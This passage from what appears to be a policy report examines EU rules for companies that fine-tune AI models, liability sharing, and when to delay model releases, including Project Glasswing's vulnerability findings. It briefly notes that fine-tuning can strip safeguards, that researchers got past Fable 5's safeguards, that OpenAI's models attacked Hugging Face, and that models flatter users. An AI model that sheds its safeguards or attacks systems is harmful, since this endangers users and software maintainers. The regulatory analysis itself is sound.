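The one-third rule is easy to apply, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) write in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a downstream developer can increase risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and can do either by accident.

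A company can remove a model's safeguards or extend its abilities without much computing power. *Deep Ignorance* showed that fine-tuning on harmless text can undo a safeguard. A company can also connect a model to software that lets it search the web, run programs and work through long tasks. This can greatly increase what the model can do without further training, so it adds nothing to the count of training operations.

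Hacker and Holweg add that a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the new data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. They would keep the one-third rule but add a second test called consequence scanning. Before releasing a modified model, a company would consider everyone the change could affect and how badly it could hurt them. If the company found a major new risk, it would become a provider however little computing power it had used.

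Under this test, connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually not make a company a provider, but connecting it to a nuclear safety agency's files might. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually be harmless, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not.

This scan catches obviously dangerous changes that the Commission's rule could miss. It is less useful against emergent misalignment, because the data looks harmless to anyone who reads it, and only a test of the finished model would reveal the problem. The company also runs the scan itself and has an interest in finding nothing.

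Requiring every company that fine-tunes a model to meet a provider's full duties would be excessive. Williams and colleagues point out that downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world and are growing in number. Many also lack the access or information to find the risks they create. But the original developer cannot predict every change others will make.

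Williams and colleagues consider three responses: regulate the companies that modify models, make the original developers guard against harmful modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law. They recommend starting with guidance and including modification risks in any rules for original developers. Governments should also be ready to regulate companies that modify models directly if some can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

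This order makes sense for hosted models. A developer that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can screen the customer's data, limit what the customer can change and test the result before the customer uses it. A developer that releases open weights has to do all its safety work before release, for instance by checking how easily fine-tuning removes the safeguards. After that, only the companies that change the model can prevent the harm, so direct rules for them matter more.

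### Testing the model before and after the change

Hacker and Holweg propose "federated compliance", in which the companies share the testing. The developer tests the original model in general conditions, and the software firm tests its modified version for its intended use. To find where a fault came from, they run the same tests on both versions and compare the results.

For example, they could give both versions the same 2,000 recorded consultations. If the original invented a dose in 4 notes and the fine-tuned version did so in 20, chance alone would produce such a large gap less than once in 500 comparisons. The fine-tuning probably caused most of the errors, and the software firm should look at its data. If both versions invented a dose in about 20 notes, the firm should report the problem to the developer.

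Hacker and Holweg would divide liability in the same way. If the original model produces the harmful output no more often than chance could explain, only the company that changed the model would pay. If both the original model and the change contributed to the harm, the injured person could claim from either company. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market counts as a manufacturer, but it can avoid liability for defects in parts it did not change.

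The comparison is possible only if someone has kept the original model after the developer replaces it. Hacker and Holweg therefore suggest a store where developers could voluntarily deposit original versions. If a developer had not deposited its model, a new law could require courts to presume that the original was at fault until the developer proved otherwise. The developer could do this by showing its evidence to a neutral expert, without publishing the model.

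Some faults are hard to attribute to either version. For example, fine-tuning on harmless medical notes may remove the original model's refusals. Under the comparison, the software firm would be responsible, because the problem appeared only after its change. But the developer could have foreseen that customers would fine-tune the model, and could have tested for this once on behalf of them all. The developer could probably prevent this kind of fault at the lowest cost, even though its own version passes the test.

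Small firms would find full comparative testing expensive, so Hacker and Holweg would let them rely on consequence scanning, standard forms and established codes of conduct. Small firms' liability would stay the same, because their mistakes hurt patients just as badly as a large company's.

### What the companies tell each other

The hospital sees the errors, the software firm knows what it changed, and the developer knows how it trained the model. Preventing harm often depends on getting this information to a company that can use it.

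EU law is fairly clear about what information must pass down the chain. The developer must tell companies that build on its model what the model can and cannot do. Much of this can go in a model card, which Teichmann says should cover the training data, the intended uses, known failures and how well the model works for different groups of people. If the software firm's product is high-risk, the firm uses this information to assess its own risks, then writes instructions for the hospital. If the developer warns that the model often invents missing numbers, for example, the firm could build a dose check and the hospital could train its doctors to look for invented doses.

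Less information has to pass back up the chain. Logs from high-risk systems can help the software firm and the developer trace an error. But logs of medical consultations contain private information, and data protection law encourages companies to keep as little of it as possible. Teichmann suggests removing names or combining records, though the developer may need the exact words of a consultation to reproduce an error.

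According to Orrick, the Act does not require a company that modifies a model to tell the original developer what it has changed. Orrick therefore recommends that developers require this disclosure in their contracts. A developer can require the company to report changes promptly, provide documents and allow audits. The developer can also limit which changes the company may make and charge it for updating the model's documentation.

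Some of these terms improve safety by giving the developer information it needs, while others mainly move costs between the companies. Orrick also suggests that the software firm should reimburse the developer for any fine that results from the firm's breach of contract. This gives the firm a reason to be careful, but a firm worth €2 million cannot cover a €15 million fine. A large developer can also insist on such a term when its customer has little choice, even if the developer could have prevented the problem more cheaply.

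Contracts can move costs towards the developer too. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had produced. De Chiara and colleagues think such a promise can attract customers and also commit the company to preventing infringements, since it will have to pay for them. A similar promise about wrong doses would give a developer a reason to improve accuracy even where the law made the hospital pay.

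Many developers warn users to check everything the AI produces. This may reduce what the developer owes its customers, but product liability law often prevents companies from using contracts to avoid claims from injured people. An injured patient could still sue, and the contract would mostly determine how the companies split the compensation.

Contracts are harder to use with open-weight models. The AI Act's open-source exemptions apply only if the licence lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission allows reasonable safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk but, as Orrick notes, has not defined which terms are acceptable. A developer that made every user report changes or submit to audits might lose the exemptions. The software firm can still report a fault voluntarily, and has a practical reason to if it expects to build its next product on the developer's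 next model.

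## When is it worth waiting, and when is it better to learn from use?

Testing a model for longer may reveal a danger before release, but people go without the model while they wait, and some dangers appear only when people use it. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the developer can undo a release that goes wrong and whether anyone will learn about the danger during the wait.

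### A two-period example

Suppose a new model will be useful for two six-month periods before a better one replaces it. It brings society $10 billion in benefits per period, and there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous.

If the developer cannot withdraw the model, perhaps because it has published the weights, a dangerous model does 200 of damage. Releasing it now is worth the benefits of both periods minus the expected damage:

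20 − 0.1 × 200 = 0

If the developer can withdraw the model after one period, a dangerous model does only 50 of damage. People get the first period's benefits either way, but the second period's only if the model is safe:

10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 14

The developer could instead spend the first period testing. If the tests would certainly reveal any danger, the developer will release the model only if it is safe, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. But if only use reveals the danger, the developer learns nothing from the tests and faces the same risk six months later, with half the benefits gone.

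| Choice | The developer cannot withdraw the model | The developer can withdraw it after one period |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 14 |
| Wait one period, and tests reveal the danger | 9 | 9 |
| Wait one period, but only use reveals the danger | 0 | 5 |

The zero in the last row means the developer should not release the model at all, because one period of benefits is worth less than the expected damage of 20.

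With these figures, waiting for a conclusive test is better than releasing the model if the chance of danger is above about 5% for a model that nobody can withdraw, or above 20% for one that the developer can withdraw. Real tests miss some dangerous models, and for the model that nobody can withdraw, waiting is worthwhile only if the tests catch more than about 53% of them.

A release can also become harder to undo over time. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who work either with their own skill or with AI and tend to copy their more successful peers. Their skills improve with practice and fade when they rely on AI. In the model, a temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave people dependent on it after the advantage has gone. If doctors respond this way, a hospital could easily give up its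 note-writing assistant after a month but might struggle to after five years, so it makes sense to look hardest for faults soon after release.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that detecting and reversing a fault can never replace prevention if the harm is irreversible. Their proof assumes that no reviewer can stop the harmful action before it takes effect. That may be true of an AI agent that sends bank payments instantly, but not of an assistant whose drafts a doctor has to sign.

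### Whether time or use reveals the danger

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI, largely because they make different assumptions about how people find out that it is dangerous.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn as time passes, however many of them use AI. In their economic model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some of the sectors that have switched will then be unable to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. If the initial chance of a disaster is *μ* and *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, the chance that remains after *t* quiet years is:

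*μ*e^(−*λt*) / (*μ*e^(−*λt*) + 1 − *μ*)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance that AI will eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the disaster arrives at a rate of 0.05 a year, or after 20 years on average. The chance falls to about 13% after ten years without a disaster, 8% after 20 and 3% after 40. Because the chance falls slowly, society should adopt AI slowly too, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. In their example, half of the sectors that have adopted AI could not switch back, and the yearly damage is one to five times what a sector produces. Full adoption should then take about 40 years, or almost 60 if AI improves faster, mainly because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

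Private firms would adopt AI sooner than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. Their figures for the pace of adoption are only illustrative, but actual adoption has been much faster. ChatGPT reached 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people learn by using AI. If a quarter of society uses a dangerous technology in the first period, there is a 25% chance that the danger comes to light. If everyone uses it, the danger is certain to. When society can stop using AI later, it should adopt it fully at the start if:

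*b* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b* − *μd* > 0

Here *b* is the benefit per period, *d* is the damage per period if AI is dangerous, *μ* is the chance that it is, and *δ* is how much the second period counts compared with the first. If *b* = 10, *d* = 50 and *δ* = 1, society should go ahead when *μ* is below 33%. If people learned nothing from use, the limit would be 20%. When *μ* is between 20% and 33%, society expects a loss in the first period but accepts it to find out whether the technology is safe.

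The answer changes if society can never stop using AI. Someone who expects AI to do more good than harm should adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn, because the evidence may show that adopting it was a mistake. Someone who expects more harm than good may still want a little early use, if good results could justify more.

Whether to wait or learn from use depends on the danger. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when their conditions resemble real use, as they often do for medicines and buildings. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. A chatbot may discourage pupils by making it easy to cheat but may also give each pupil a tutor, and a short test cannot show which effect will be larger after several years. Developers can measure a model's hacking skill before release much more easily, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra. This suggests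 waiting for the results of hacking tests but learning how AI affects schools by using it there, preferably in a few schools first. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans similarly prefers small experiments to a general pause.

### Optimistic developers and limited tests

The developer usually decides when to release a model, and it may be more optimistic than everyone else. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) show in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* why this optimism makes it less effective to charge developers for the harm they cause. Even a charge equal to the full harm is too weak if the developer underestimates the risk.

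Suppose the developer of the model that nobody can withdraw keeps all the benefits and pays for all the damage. The developer thinks the chance of danger is 1%, when it is really 10%. It expects to pay only 2 for damage, so it values release at 18 and waiting at about 10. It releases the model, although release is worth nothing to society and waiting would be worth 9.

The regulator could correct this by charging ten times the damage, but only if it knew how optimistic the developer was. It can't rely on asking, because the developer would have a reason to exaggerate its worries if seeming more worried meant paying less.

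Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator allow full release at once if the expected harm is low enough, and otherwise require a test with a limited number of users. After the test, the regulator either approves the model for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. In their economic model, this gives society the best possible result even if the developer is too optimistic or too poor to pay for the harm. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, but it does need a good risk estimate of its own.

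A limited test is useful only if it teaches people enough. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test with *n* users produces useful information with probability:

(*n*/*κ*)^*α*

Here *κ* is the number of users that makes success certain, and *α*, which is between 0 and 1, is smaller when small tests work well. If *κ* is one million, a test with 10,000 users has a 63% chance of success when *α* is 0.1, but only a 10% chance when *α* is 0.5. Common faults, such as excessive flattery, are probably closer to the first case than rare faults are.

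In the two-period example, suppose the developer first gives the model to a tenth of its users, and this is enough to reveal the danger. If the damage to those users is permanent, the trial is worth about 8, while full release and waiting are both worth nothing when only use reveals the danger. If the developer can withdraw the model and limit the damage, the trial is worth 9.5, less than the 14 from releasing to everyone at once. Limited trials are therefore most valuable for permanent harms that appear only in use. For an open-weight model, the developer would have to run the trial on a hosted version first.

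### Speed limits

A regulator can also widen access in many small steps. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a developer that learns both from use and as time passes, and that can expand its technology but never shrink it. The developer is more eager to expand than society is, because it gets more of the gains or bears less of the harm. The regulator knows no more than the developer, and is unsure how the developer learns and how eager it is to expand.

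Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend that the regulator cap how far the technology can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. For instance, it might allow a million users in the first month and ten million in the second if there has been no serious incident. To set the cap, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it ran the company itself. They prove that no tax or other rule gives society a better worst-case result. If the technology can expand only in a limited number of steps, this cap is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

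The regulator only has to stop the developer from going too fast, because the developer is keener to deploy than the regulator is. If the developer chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more soon, and society would then want it to go slowly too.

The best rule for the worst case may be too strict in more likely cases. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits and how to enforce them. They think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and have taught people a lot. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

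They also point out that slower expansion gives people time to reduce the harm, for instance by writing laws or developing safeguards. This can make waiting worthwhile even when there is nothing left to learn about the model.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic used this reasoning when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking. On 7 April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to the model so they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. According to Davison (2026), in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, the project had about 50 partners at first, and Anthropic expanded it in June.

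The partners had about two months before Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, and about five months before anyone could download an open-weight model about as good at building cyberattacks.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Glasswing as a real example of a limited test. Glasswing differs from their proposal because Anthropic, not a regulator, decided when to widen access. It was also better suited to finding flaws in software than flaws in the model's safeguards, because trusted security teams have little reason to try to bypass those safeguards. Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its public release. A developer that wants to learn about misuse from a small release has to include people who will try to misuse the model.

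### Was the head start used?

Some large companies did use it. In a May update, Anthropic said that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches (software repairs) as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. These examples come from Anthropic and its partners, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Volunteers maintain much of it, although large companies depend on it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of 97 repairs, according to the Anthropic page quoted by the software security site Openwall (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in November the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in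 Anthropic's public ledger, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed. The share of reported flaws with a known repair had fallen from about 6% to 4%.

Only 15 of these repairs had appeared in the ledger since early September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At 15 repairs every two months, repairing the other 4,866 would take more than 50 years.

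The real pace is probably faster. VulnCheck also found that 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws credit Anthropic, about twice the number of repairs in the ledger. Software makers often publish such an entry when a repair is ready, so the ledger may be missing some repairs, although Anthropic may have found some of these flaws in other work. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German website KIberblick, points out that the ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. It concludes that part of VulnCheck's criticism is right and part rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures.

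Comparing the 217 repairs with the 37,966 findings that Anthropic had listed by November would be misleading, because most of the findings were suspected flaws that nobody had yet checked. According to Anthropic's dashboard, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

Checking the software flaws that AI models find is slow because people have to do it. On one academic test, models found under 20% of flaws at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In the six months to October, Anthropic found more than 29,000 suspected flaws, but people checked only about 6,000. At that rate, checking the rest would take almost two more years, even if the models found nothing new.

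Anthropic has also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers, with a warning that some may be false. This saves Anthropic time but gives the maintainers more work. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's new scanning service did not describe security flaws.

AI has been worse at repairing software flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in a range of simulated situations. The models rarely produced a complete repair. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program worked. Newer models may do better, but for now skilled engineers need to check the repairs.

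The head start therefore helped companies that had staff to act on the findings much more than it helped volunteers. A longer head start would have given volunteers more time, but they also needed money and help. A developer that delays a release so that others can prepare should ask who will do the work and who will pay for it.

### What early caution costs

A short delay gives up much less benefit than the six-month wait in the two-period example. The 20 working days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most tests take up about 15% of a six-month period, so waiting gives up 1.5 in benefits instead of 10. If four weeks of tests were sure to reveal the danger, waiting would be worth about 16.7, which is more than the 14 from immediate release even when the developer can withdraw the model. For waiting to be better, the tests would only need to catch a little over a third of dangerous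 models.

A ten-month review, like the US target for new medicines, would leave only two months to use a safe model, with an expected value of about 3. That review would make sense only for a model the developer could not withdraw. So it matters a lot how long a test takes and how much more people learn from each extra week.

Developers have shown that they can take some precautions without long delays. OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra because of its hacking skills and still released the model within a month. Safeguards also have ongoing drawbacks, such as Fable 5's filter blocking harmless requests.

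Estimates of compliance costs are less certain, and some come from groups with ties to industry. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used figures from a study for the European Commission to estimate that the draft EU AI Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. The Centre for European Policy Studies, which had worked on that study, replied that the estimate applied the costs of high-risk AI far too widely. Nobody can yet compare either view with what companies actually spend, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

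Small firms are likely to find such rules hardest to afford, because much of the cost is the same whatever a firm's size. The Center for Data Innovation put the cost for a small firm selling or using a high-risk system at up to €400,000. That is 4% of annual turnover for a firm with €10 million, but less than 0.001% for a developer with €50 billion. Even if the true cost were a tenth of this estimate, the small firm would pay a far larger share of its turnover.

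The rules for the most capable models mostly don't affect small firms. The main duties in California and New York exempt smaller companies, and few small firms can afford to train a model that the EU's strictest duties would cover. Rules about particular uses, such as the EU's requirements for medical devices, affect small firms more.

Regulating companies only after harm can also discourage innovation. Gans cites research on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the lost inventions might have been dangerous, and patents are only a rough measure of useful products, but the example shows that companies can react strongly to the fear of lawsuits. A fair estimate of the burden of early rules should therefore compare it with the burden of the liability companies would otherwise face.
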